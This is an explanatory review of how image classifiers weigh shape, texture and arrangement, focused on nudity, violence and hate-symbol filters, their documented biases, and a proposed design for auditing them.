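Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow distort texture more than shape, so a network that relies on shape should classify the distorted images more accurately. Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs lowered the error on 15 types of corruption from 76.7 to 69.3, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. None of these corruptions appeared in the training images.

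Repainting also changes the training pictures in thousands of ways, however, and that variety could make a network more robust whether or not it follows shape. Mummadi and colleagues separated the two explanations by training ResNet-18s on edge maps, repainted photographs, repainted edge maps and mixtures of these. All the networks were right on about 87% of ordinary photographs from the 20 categories. The shape bias in the table follows from the counts in the two columns before it, which come from 100 cue-conflict images:

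| Training pictures, besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps and repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

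Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but left the network slightly less robust than ordinary training did. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles produces the robustness and that shape bias is a by-product.

Their argument that robustness does not track shape bias depends partly on how shape bias is scored. They say that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than repainted photographs, which is true of the number of shape answers but not of the ratio of shape to texture answers. On either measure, though, the ranking by shape bias does not match the ranking by robustness. Styles borrowed from other photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) also warns against crediting shape bias with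 the robustness that augmentation brings.

The same objection applies to the developmental diet. When pictures were severely degraded, the networks of Lu and colleagues were about twice as accurate as ordinary ones under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under faults such as heavy compression. Under one adversarial attack, accuracy rose from 11% to 39%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the use of shape, but training on blurred, low-contrast pictures may have made the networks robust directly. Contrast training was the main source of both the shape bias and the robustness, so the experiment cannot show that the shape bias caused the robustness.

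### Does it make a network more accurate?

Gavrikov and Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. As shape bias rose, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell, with no significant outliers. Adversarial training accounted for part of the range in accuracy, and its strongest form lowered accuracy from 76% to 56%. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with a shape bias near 50% did best against attacks and on sketches and cartoons, which lack the textures of photographs. Among the other networks, shape bias correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches and cartoons but had no clear link with robustness.

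Kim and colleagues found that whether shape bias rises or falls with accuracy depends on which networks a study compares. ResNet-50s trained in different ways were more accurate on photographs when they preferred texture, but different architectures trained in the same way were more accurate when they preferred shape. Hermann and colleagues had already found both patterns. Their augmentations raised shape bias but lowered accuracy, while across their 16 architectures the two rose together, with a correlation of 0.66.

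Greater reliance on shape can accompany either lower or higher accuracy. Heavy augmentation weakens texture, a useful cue in ImageNet photographs, so a network loses accuracy as it turns to shape. A better architecture can extract more from the same photographs. Across the 16 architectures, more accurate networks gave more shape answers (a correlation of 0.73), while texture answers were not significantly related to accuracy.

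On their own test, which uses separate images for shape and texture, Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate ResNet-50s were more sensitive to both cues. The same held for the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 transformers. They conclude that using both cues improves accuracy. This is more plausible than crediting shape alone, but the evidence is still a correlation. A network that is better at recognising clocks and strawberries in photographs will probably also be better at recognising them from their edges or surfaces, whatever made it better.

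## What classifiers of nudity, violence and other harms respond to

A harm classifier flags images in categories that a policy forbids or restricts, such as nudity, violence or hate symbols. Social media platforms use them to screen what people post, and researchers use them to filter web images before training other models on them. Some image generators run one on each picture before showing it to the user.

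The cues for harmful content usually occur together, as the cues for "cat" do. A nude photograph tends to have bare skin, the outline of a body and perhaps a bedroom in the background. A filter that relies on skin may flag a wrestling match, and one that relies on photographic detail may miss nudity in a drawing. A filter with either problem could still be highly accurate on typical images.

### How harm classifiers work

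The earliest nudity filters relied on colour, measuring the fraction of an image's pixels that looked like skin. With a limit of 40%, for example, a filter would flag a close-up of a face but not a small nude figure on a wide beach. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, point out that the result also depended on the lighting and the person's skin colour. These filters could misclassify people in bikinis, especially people with larger bodies.

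Convolutional networks later outperformed these earlier methods. They can use any cue that separates the allowed examples from the forbidden ones. Their training labels may come from another program. According to Riccio and colleagues, the nudity detector NudeNet first trained on 160,000 images that a Yahoo classifier had labelled automatically, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

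Another type uses CLIP, the vision-language model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. Some of these filters have a "head", a small classifier trained on the embeddings of labelled images. Others need no training. They compare the picture's embedding $u$ with the embedding $v$ of a forbidden concept, such as "nude", using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

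The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with a filter that replaces flagged pictures with black ones. The filter represents the picture and each of its concepts as lists of numbers, then measures how similar the picture's list is to each concept's. The similarity is 1 if the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The filter flags the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeds a threshold.

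The newest type of classifier is a vision-language model that takes a written policy along with the picture and outputs whether the picture breaks the policy. In *SafeVision* (2025), Xu, Pan and colleagues describe a model that can handle a new category without further training when someone adds a definition to its prompt. Its training labels also came partly from other models, because the team kept a picture only if four vision-language models agreed that it fitted the category.

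The wording of the policy affects the result. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, asked GPT-4V whether pictures were safe, with and without definitions of what counts as unsafe. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe pictures that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

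A classifier that flags 80 of 100 unsafe pictures, and 40 safe ones by mistake, has a precision of 67%, a recall of 80% and an F1 of 0.73. GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.61 without definitions in its prompt, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that included them.

### Harmless photographs that filters flag

*Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tests three filters for "not safe for work" images: a convolutional network, CLIP with a trained head, and the filter from Stable Diffusion. It uses two collections of harmless photographs of people. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) comes from an automatic search of the web, and MSCOCO shows everyday scenes. Annotators had recorded how they perceived each person's gender and skin tone and, for GCC, age. The control was 11,685 pictures without people.

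Every picture was harmless, so every flag was a false positive. The table gives the share of pictures that each filter flagged:

| Filter | No people | GCC, women | GCC, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.09% | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| CLIP with a trained head | 0.01% | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| CLIP compared with concepts | 1.12% | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

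(The paper prints 0.397% for the first figure, but the network flagged ten of the 11,685 pictures, which is 0.09%.)

All three filters flagged women more often than men, although the difference for the last filter on MSCOCO is negligible. Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the few flagged men had features that people associate with femininity, though the researchers give no count.

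The filters also flagged pictures of people with lighter skin more often. On GCC, CLIP with a trained head flagged 8.4% of pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1.9% of pictures of darker-skinned people. But there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and the convolutional network's rate for darker skin on GCC is based on a single flagged picture.

The filters differed in which age group they flagged most often. CLIP with a trained head flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for ages 30 to 64 and 1.2% for children under 15. The other two filters flagged pictures of children most often, at 1.1% and 9.1%. Many of these pictures showed babies with few or no clothes, which suggests that bare skin was one cue.

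The audit shows whom the filters wrongly flag but not why, since photographs of women and men may also differ in clothing, pose and distance from the camera. The gap between women and men for CLIP with a trained head was 17.9 points on GCC but 4.3 on MSCOCO. Because the filter was the same, the gap must depend partly on what the photographs of women in each collection show. Leu and colleagues also analysed gender, skin tone and age one at a time, so a difference in one could partly reflect a difference in another. They did not test the filters on unsafe images, so the audit does not measure how many each filter misses.

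Riccio and colleagues ran three other filters on 3,173 painted nudes from the online collection WikiArt, tagged "male-nude" or "female-nude". NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector, a filter from the dating app Bumble, flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, and OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. Clothing is a less likely explanation for the gaps in the first two filters because both sexes were nude, though their poses may have differed.

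### What heat maps can show

Leu and colleagues also made heat maps, which colour each part of a picture by how much it contributed to the filter's answer. For the convolutional network they used Grad-CAM, which combines the network's internal channels, giving more weight to those that raise the score for the chosen label. For the two CLIP filters they used RISE, which hides random regions of the picture many times and records how the score changes.

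On wrongly flagged pictures, the maps for the convolutional network highlighted people eating, hands and women's faces. The maps for CLIP with a trained head highlighted faces in almost every picture. In one photograph, the highlighted region was the face of a woman standing beside a man who had far more skin showing. The filter that compares pictures with concepts sometimes reacted to food, such as sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The other two filters flagged no pictures that contained only food. Leu and colleagues suspect that some of the filter's undisclosed concepts have shapes similar to these foods.

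A heat map shows which part of an image affects a classifier's score, but not which cue in that part matters. Suppose a filter gives a portrait a nudity score of 0.9, but only 0.3 when a mask covers the face. The map will highlight the face, but a face has skin colour, smooth texture, an outline, lips and perhaps make-up, and the map would look the same whichever of these mattered. An experimenter can separate these cues by turning the picture grey, or by giving the face another texture while keeping its outline.

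The researchers looked for themes in the maps of wrongly flagged pictures, and for the convolutional network they chose examples with a confidence above 0.9. The paper doesn't compare these maps with maps of pictures the filter did not flag, so the filter might respond to faces in every photograph of a person, flagged or not. RISE has a further problem because its masked pictures are unfamiliar to the filter. The maps are therefore a good source of hypotheses, such as the one about food shapes, which altered images could then test.

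### Nudity in paintings, cartoons and sketches

Paintings and drawings can show a body without the fine detail of a photograph. Riccio and colleagues compared how their three filters treated the WikiArt nudes, 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored between 2016 and 2023, and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit. The table shows the share of each that the filters flagged:

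| Filter | Censored art | WikiArt nudes | Pornographic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Riccio and colleagues count all the art as safe, though they accept that the line between art and pornography is disputed. Private Detector flagged the least art but also missed 28% of the pornography, so it was probably more permissive rather than better at telling the two apart.

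All three filters flagged the censored art more often than the WikiArt nudes. About two-thirds of the censored works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so realistic detail may be one reason. Results for individual painters also suggest that style matters. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only three of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, whose figures are more simplified. Subject and composition could also explain these differences. The censored works that all three flagged tended to show the body in the centre with few other objects.

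The researchers then trained the filters further, using WikiArt nudes as safe examples and Reddit pornography as unsafe ones. All three were right more than 95% of the time on new pictures from these two sources. But they recognised only about 60% of the censored art as safe, and Private Detector's share fell from 78.5% to 57.9%. Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information might not be enough to tell this art from pornography.

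Another possible explanation is that the filters learned to tell paintings from photographs, which would have worked if the safe examples were mostly paintings and the unsafe ones mostly photographs. They would then tend to flag photographic art, which makes up much of the censored set. Testing the filters on safe photographs and explicit paintings would distinguish between the two explanations.

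Riccio and colleagues got a better result with CLIP by comparing each picture with five phrases for artistic nudity, such as "Fine Art Nudity", and five for pornography. This method classified 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, but flagged only 82.8% of the pornography, less than NudeNet or OpenNSFW2. They present this as evidence for combining images with text. But the phrases were the same for every picture, so CLIP's information about each artwork came only from its pixels. The pictures must therefore contain useful information that the retrained filters had not used.

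The closest thing to an outline test of nudity detection comes from AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Content Moderation*. They tested seven models on 800 photographs, 900 cartoons and 1,000 sketches. Half of the photographs showed nude people. The cartoons included 400 pornographic ones and the sketches 500, and the rest of each set was harmless. Most of the models had to choose one word from "nude", "porn", "naked", "sex" and "normal". The table shows the share of nude or pornographic pictures that each model missed:

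| Model | Photographs | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 3.0% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.0% | 6.75% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.0% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.25% | 1.25% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 4.25% | 1.25% | 19.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 11B Vision | 16.75% | 2.75% | 20.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 33.0% | 7.0% | 32.6% |

GPT-4o missed about the same share of sketches as photographs, and it wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless sketches. If the sketches were plain line drawings, GPT-4o could not have relied on skin colour or texture to classify them. Llama 3.2's miss rate was more than four times as high for sketches as for photographs, which is consistent with relying more on photographic detail.

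However, the photographs showed naked people in places such as forests, supermarkets and streets, whereas the cartoons and sketches were pornographic. Explicit content may be easier to recognise than plain nudity, which could offset the loss of colour and texture. OpenAI's moderation model, which has a category for sexual content, may have missed a third of the photographs because it did not classify nudity alone as sexual. Sketches also include lines inside the body, so even a perfect score would not show that the model used the outline. A fairer test would compare photographs and sketches of the same scenes.

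The same paper shows why a high score on violent images can establish little. Llama 3.2 correctly labelled 98.6% of 350 pictures of blood and injuries, but the set had no harmless pictures, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Llama Guard scored 0%, mostly because it answered with its category for intellectual property. A separate test on 800 videos did include harmless clips, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 95.5%. Some of the harmless clips showed sport, eating and walking, so the setting may have helped it recognise the fights.

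### From photographs to AI-generated pictures

Qu and colleagues tested classifiers on about 10,000 images in 11 categories, half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labelled the images themselves. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47), so some of the classifiers' errors may be cases on which people would also disagree. The table shows F1 scores for two categories, with a dash where the classifier does not cover the category:

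| Classifier | Trained on | Sexual, web | Sexual, AI | Violence, web | Violence, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real images | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| NSFW_Detector, CLIP with a trained head | Real images | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | No extra training | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| Q16, CLIP compared with two learned prompts | Real images | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
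| MultiHeaded, CLIP with trained heads | AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General images and text | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4V | General images and text | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

The classifiers trained on real images did worse on AI-generated ones, and MultiHeaded, which was trained on AI-generated images, did worse on real ones. This is good evidence that the source of the training images matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA also did much better on the AI-generated images. The two halves of the collection differ in content as well as style, and some of the AI-generated images may have been easier to classify.

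To separate style from content, Qu and colleagues altered realistic unsafe images that the relevant classifiers had recognised. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also rebuilt it as a grid of smaller images in three sizes. After they removed cases where the content had changed, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally recognised fewer of the images as the style grew stronger or the grid finer.

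As in the tests on repainted and shuffled photographs, the scene stays the same while its appearance changes. The results are strong evidence that style affects the classifiers' answers, but 17 pictures are too few to show by how much. The classifiers had got all the originals right, so their scores could only fall. Repainting and grids change several cues at once, so the test doesn't show whether the classifiers depended on texture, local shape or colour.

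### Changing only the harmful detail

An image can be hateful because of one small symbol in an otherwise harmless picture. In *UnsafeBench*, Q16 had the highest F1 for hateful images, at only 0.533, and GPT-4V scored 0.423. GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe images in this category and missed 14.4% of the hateful ones, while Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% and missed 30.6%. Both missed 58 of the same hateful images, some of which contained well-known hate symbols. The classifiers may have failed to notice the symbols, failed to recognise them or misjudged the context.

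Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPairs*, tested whether models respond to the detail that makes a picture harmful. They built 1,510 pairs (3,020 images) across nine categories, or ten according to the paper's figures. Each pair has an unsafe image and an edited copy without the harmful detail. They made the copies in four steps:

1. They took an unsafe image from an existing collection, LlavaGuard, along with the policy it broke and a written explanation of why.
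2. GPT-4o wrote a short instruction for an edit that would remove the problem and change as little as possible.
3. An image-editing model carried out the instruction four times, starting from different random values.
4. GPT-4o answered about five yes-or-no questions about each result, to check that the harmful detail had changed and everything else had not.

About 72% of the edits failed the last step, for example because the editing model had also changed the look of a flag. The researchers checked the rest by hand and rejected another 23%.

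Eight vision-language models then received each image with the policy and had to decide whether it was safe. Recall and accuracy below are the published figures, and the share of safe copies that each model passed follows from them, because half the images were safe:

| Model | Unsafe originals flagged | Safe copies passed | Accuracy | Accuracy on LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.2% | 81.8% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
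| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 61.7% | 78.1% | 69.9% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 43.6% | 90.6% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4o | 39.2% | 87.0% | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| InternVL3 14B | 20.9% | 94.9% | 57.9% | 62.5% |

A model that ignored the harmful detail would tend to give both images in a pair the same answer and score 50%. All eight models did better than that, so they used the detail to some extent. But their most common error by far was to call both images safe. GPT-4o flagged 39.2% of the unsafe images and passed 87.0% of the safe ones, so it was right about both images in between 26% and 39% of pairs.

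The models might have detected the detail but given it too little weight, or their image encoders might not have distinguished the two pictures. Helbling and colleagues found some support for the second explanation in LLaVA 1.5, which was more likely to misclassify a pair when its encoder's embeddings of the two images were more similar. GPT-4o's errors fit the first explanation better, because the researchers accepted an edited picture only after GPT-4o had correctly answered specific questions about it. GPT-4o could apparently detect many of these details when asked about them, although the check covered only the edited copies and excluded those on which it failed.

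*SafetyPairs* controls for people, background and style much better than a comparison of unrelated pictures, because most of the scene stays the same. But it changes an object or action rather than a single visual cue. Removing a weapon removes its outline, metallic surface and colour at once, so the result cannot show which of them a model used. The safe image is also always the edited one, so a model could do better than chance by detecting traces of editing, and a classifier trained on such pairs might learn to associate those traces with safety.

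### Outline, texture and scrambled-image tests together

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* reports tests of the same object classifiers on photographs cut into 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 grids and scrambled, repainted photographs, two-tone pictures and silhouettes. Ordinary networks did much better than adversarially trained ones on the scrambled photographs, which the paper attributes to the ordinary networks' ability to use texture.

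Limited searches of the research literature found no published audit that runs outline, texture and scrambled-image tests together on a harm classifier, but one may exist.

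## Building an outline, texture and scramble audit for a category of harm

An auditor running outline, texture and scrambled-image tests together on a harm classifier would have to build the audit from the object-recognition tests. The design below is a proposal, and the flag rates in its worked example are invented.

### Which cue should decide

In the object-recognition tests, researchers compared a network's answers with those of people, who nearly always went by shape. Harm categories have no default cue like this, because a written policy defines what belongs in them, and different policies depend on different cues. An auditor therefore has to first work out from the policy which cue the classifier should rely on.

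Hive, which sells moderation models, publishes definitions of this kind. According to its *Visual Moderation* page, its knife model covers kitchen knives, box cutters, machetes and swords, including plastic and sheathed ones, but not scissors, axes or saws. All of these can be made of steel, so the model has to distinguish them by shape rather than surface. Its blood model, which covers bleeding wounds but not bruises without blood, depends more on colour and surface. Its fight model covers people punching or choking each other, but not a boxing match or someone hitting a punchbag. All of these scenes can contain a fist, so the correct label depends on how the people relate to each other and where they are.

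| Category | What the rule mainly depends on | A change that should keep the flag | A change that should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate symbol | Form of the symbol, then its context | Printing it in another colour | Rearranging its lines into another figure |
| Knife | Form of the blade | Putting it in a cloth sheath | Replacing it with a steel ruler |
| Blood and gore | Colour and surface | Moving the bloodstain | Replacing the blood with mud |
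| Fight | Relation between people | Changing their clothes | Having the same people hug |

Relying more on shape is not always better. A pool of blood can have almost any outline, so a gore classifier that ignored colour and texture would miss a lot of gore. Training on repainted photographs, which makes object classifiers rely more on shape, could make a gore classifier worse.

For hate symbols, the outline is necessary but often not enough to identify a violation. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, and its *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) describes how Meta sorts such symbols into three groups. Meta treats a few notorious symbols as violations in themselves. It also treats a much larger group as violations unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion. The third group is a very short list of symbols that also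 have common harmless uses, which Meta removes only when the context points to a banned ideology.

The Odal rune is on the third list. Meta removed a post that combined the rune with a swastika necklace and a slogan white supremacists use, but left up drawings of the same rune wrapped around a sword. The Board agreed with both decisions. Because the right decision can differ for the same symbol, an outline test for hate symbols has a clear right answer only for the notorious group.

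The style of a picture can also change the right answer. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy allows photographs of painted or sculpted nudes, but removes AI-generated and other digital nudes whether or not they look photorealistic. Two pictures with the same body outline can therefore need opposite answers. Hive's knife model is supposed to return "no knife" for drawings and other non-photographic pictures, so a black silhouette of a knife, the simplest outline test, would be a poor measure of its accuracy.

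### Why the shape-bias score does not fit

To calculate shape bias, a tester has to distinguish answers that match the shape, the texture or neither. A harm classifier often gives only two answers, flag or no flag. If a picture shows a knife in a patterned cloth sheath, flagging it matches the outline and not flagging it matches the cloth. But the classifier also gives no flag when it can't recognize the picture at all.

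This makes the score meaningless for some classifiers. Suppose an auditor shows a classifier 200 knives in patterned cloth and 200 bare steel rulers, and it flags none of them. It appears to follow the surface on all 200 knives and the outline on all 200 rulers, so its shape bias is 200/400, or 50%. A classifier that flags everything also scores 50%.

### A two-by-two design

A better design combines two outlines with two surfaces and records how often the classifier flags each of the four combinations. For the knife category, the auditor could photograph kitchen knives and steel rulers of similar length, each bare and then in a close-fitting cover of the same patterned cloth. Photographs of real objects avoid the mixed cues that style transfer produces, and under Hive's definition, a sheathed knife still counts as a knife.

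Suppose the auditor takes 200 photographs for each combination, and the classifier flags them at these rates:

| | Bare steel | Patterned cloth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | 90% | 25% | 65 points |
| Ruler | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Difference | 30 points | 20 points | |

The surface effect is the average change in the flag rate when steel replaces cloth, and the outline effect is the average change when a knife replaces a ruler:

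$$\text{surface effect} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.25) + (0.60 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.60$$

$$\text{outline effect} = \frac{(0.90 - 0.60) + (0.25 - 0.05)}{2} = 0.25$$

The classifier uses both cues, but it relies more than twice as much on steel texture as on a knife's outline. Under a policy that defines knives by their form, the outline should matter more.

The interaction is the difference between the two surface differences, $0.65 - 0.55 = 0.10$. Steel raises the flag rate by 10 points more for knives than for rulers, but it multiplies the odds of a flag by a similar factor for both. For knives, the odds go from 1:3 with a cloth covering to 9:1 in steel, a factor of 27. For rulers, they go from 1:19 to 3:2, a factor of 28.5. This suggests that the classifier isn't looking for the combination of steel and a blade, since one that simply added up separate evidence for steel and for the outline could produce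 these figures.

The interaction may also be due to chance. The 95% margin of error for a flag rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is approximately

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the cloth-covered knives, this is $1.96 \sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 / 200}$, or about 6 points, so the true rate is probably between 19% and 31%. The margins for the other three combinations range from 3 to 7 points. The surface and outline effects each have a margin of about 5 points, so both are clearly real. The margin for the interaction is about 10 points, as large as the interaction itself, and halving it would take 800 images per combination. These formulas assume 200 separate cases, and 200 photographs of the same five knives would give much less evidence.

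The same data give a shape bias of 32.5%, because the classifier followed the outline on 50 cloth-covered knives and 80 steel rulers out of 400. With two possible answers and equal numbers of images, the score always equals one half plus half the difference between the outline effect and the surface effect:

$$0.5 + \frac{0.25 - 0.60}{2} = 0.325$$

A classifier with an outline effect of 0.05 and a surface effect of 0.40 would also score 32.5%, although it barely responds to the outline.

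### The errors a user would meet

The classifier in the example wrongly flags 60% of steel rulers, so it would block many posts with pictures of rulers, and perhaps of other steel tools. It also misses 75% of the cloth-covered knives and 10% of the bare ones. Which error matters more depends partly on how common each kind of picture is. If a marketplace receives 1,000 photographs of steel rulers and 20 of cloth-covered knives in a month, the classifier will wrongly flag about 600 of the rulers and miss about 15 of the knives.

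Wrong flags are a particular problem because harmful posts are rare. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,000 random posts from the social media platform Bluesky in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* and judged only 2.7% of them unsafe. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In 10,000 such posts it would correctly flag 243 and wrongly flag about 487, so two out of three flags would be mistakes. A classifier that relies on a cue found in many harmless pictures, such as steel, can easily flag 5% of safe posts by mistake.

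### Scrambled versions and equal damage

Scrambling the photographs from the two-by-two design shows whether the classifier relies on how the parts are arranged. The expected result again depends on the policy. A gore classifier should still flag a bloody photograph after a coarse shuffle, because the blood is still visible, but a shuffled photograph of a fight no longer shows the relation between the people that a fight classifier needs.

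An audit that scrambles pictures of fights also needs scrambled versions of matching harmless pictures. The auditor could photograph the same two actors, in the same clothes and room, once fighting and once hugging, then scramble both photographs. Suppose the classifier flags 80% of the intact fights, 70% of the scrambled fights and 65% of the scrambled hugs. It is then more likely to be reacting to the room, the clothes or close contact between bodies than to signs of violence such as a fist or a grimace.

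Shuffling also creates false edges, so the auditor should include a version that has the grid lines but leaves the pieces in place, as Burgert and colleagues did. Posed photographs can often test whether a classifier relies on arrangement without cutting up the image. For example, *Knife and Threat Detectors* (2020) used the pose of a knife to infer a threat. An auditor could photograph the same person holding the same knife over a chopping board and pointing it at someone.

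An auditor who wants to compare the loss from scrambling with the loss from smoothing the surface has to make the two operations equally damaging. One way is to use the index that Jiang and colleagues proposed, though it has the weaknesses of its hand-made measurements. Another is to adjust the strength of each operation until people's accuracy under the written policy falls by the same amount. Neither method guarantees that the two sets of altered pictures are equally unfamiliar to the classifier.

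### A human baseline under the same policy

People should judge the same pictures as the classifier, at the same resolution, using the same written policy and the same two answers. They should also name the object in a separate question. If people flag 95% of the cloth-covered knives and the classifier flags 25%, the classifier is probably at fault. If people flag only 30%, the cover may hide too much of the blade, or they may have recognised the knife and thought the policy allowed it. Their answers to the separate question would show which.

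Majumdar and colleagues had two team members label each post independently and a third settle disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81. Using a second classifier's output in place of such human labels is risky. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compares three safety classifiers with human labels on 400 AI-generated pictures. OpenAI's moderation model matched the human labels on 89.2% of them, but Stable Diffusion's filter matched on only 59.0%.

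The policy text is part of what the audit tests. Majumdar and colleagues gave vision-language models either short definitions of Bluesky's labels or detailed rules with exceptions, and the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged. People who saw only the short definitions would not be a fair comparison for a model given the detailed rules.

Models that read a policy can also react to an alarming object regardless of the rule. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes a test for this. It groups 434 images by visible cues such as weapons, blood or hate symbols, and pairs images with each of 16 Meta rules, most of which may have nothing to do with the picture. It then measures how often a model reports a violation of a rule that does not apply. In the knife audit, the auditor could ask whether the steel knife breaks a rule on spam.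 A "yes" would suggest that the model was reacting to the knife and not applying the rule.

### The deployed threshold and all the others

Most classifiers return a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a picture is flagged. With OpenAI's *Moderation* service, for example, developers can use the scores to enforce their own policies. Only the threshold in use affects users, so the auditor should first report the four flag rates at that threshold.

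A result at one threshold does not show whether a different one would fix the problem, so the auditor can calculate the area under the ROC curve, which covers every threshold. This is the probability that a randomly chosen knife scores higher than a randomly chosen ruler, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If three knives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three rulers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the knife scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the area is 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches two knives and wrongly flags one ruler. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches the third knife without flagging another ruler.

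Helbling and colleagues ran this kind of check on their edited image pairs and found that the pairs were generally harder to classify than ordinary test images, regardless of the threshold. Some classifiers allow only a partial check. Microsoft's harm classifier for images, for example, returns only the severities 0, 2, 4 and 6, so an auditor can test just three useful thresholds.

Flag rates also depend on how strict a classifier is, so differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the same set of generated pictures as unsafe, but all four showed the same pattern across the experiment's seven conditions.

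### Controls

Outline and surface are rarely the only differences between two sets of photographs. At least four other properties need controls:

- **Skin area.** Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, measure exposed skin by dividing the number of body-skin pixels by the number of pixels the whole person covers, including face, hair and clothes. If a person covers 10,000 pixels and 2,000 of them are bare body skin, the ratio is 20%. Unlike the share of the whole picture, which the earliest nudity filters used, it does not fall when the person stands further away.
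- **Gender and skin tone.** Leu and colleagues found that nudity filters flag harmless photographs of women more often than those of men. The auditor should therefore photograph every combination with people of different genders and skin tones in the same clothes and pose.
- **Background.** Hive's knife model has separate classes for knives in a kitchen and knives elsewhere, so a chopping board can change the correct class. All four combinations should appear against the same backgrounds.
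- **Image style.** Photographs, paintings, cartoons and AI-generated pictures should not be mixed unevenly across the four combinations.

Safe and unsafe test images can easily differ in style as well as content. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports how well a very simple classifier, given only coarse colour statistics, separated safe from unsafe cases in five public benchmarks. The area under its ROC curve was 1.00, 0.99 and 0.89 on three of them and about 0.59, close to guessing, on the other two. A harm classifier could score well on the first three without recognising anything harmful.

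An auditor can run the same check on the knife photographs before testing the harm classifier. If colour statistics alone separate the steel knives from the steel rulers, the photographer probably used different lighting or backgrounds. The check needs more care for gore, because colour is one of the cues the classifier should use.

Where perfect matching is impossible, a regression can estimate the effects together. Abdel Magid and colleagues used one to study how race, gender and their interaction affect reward models, programs that score the quality of AI-generated images. The knife audit could use the same form:

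$$\text{flag rate} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 O + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (O \times S)$$

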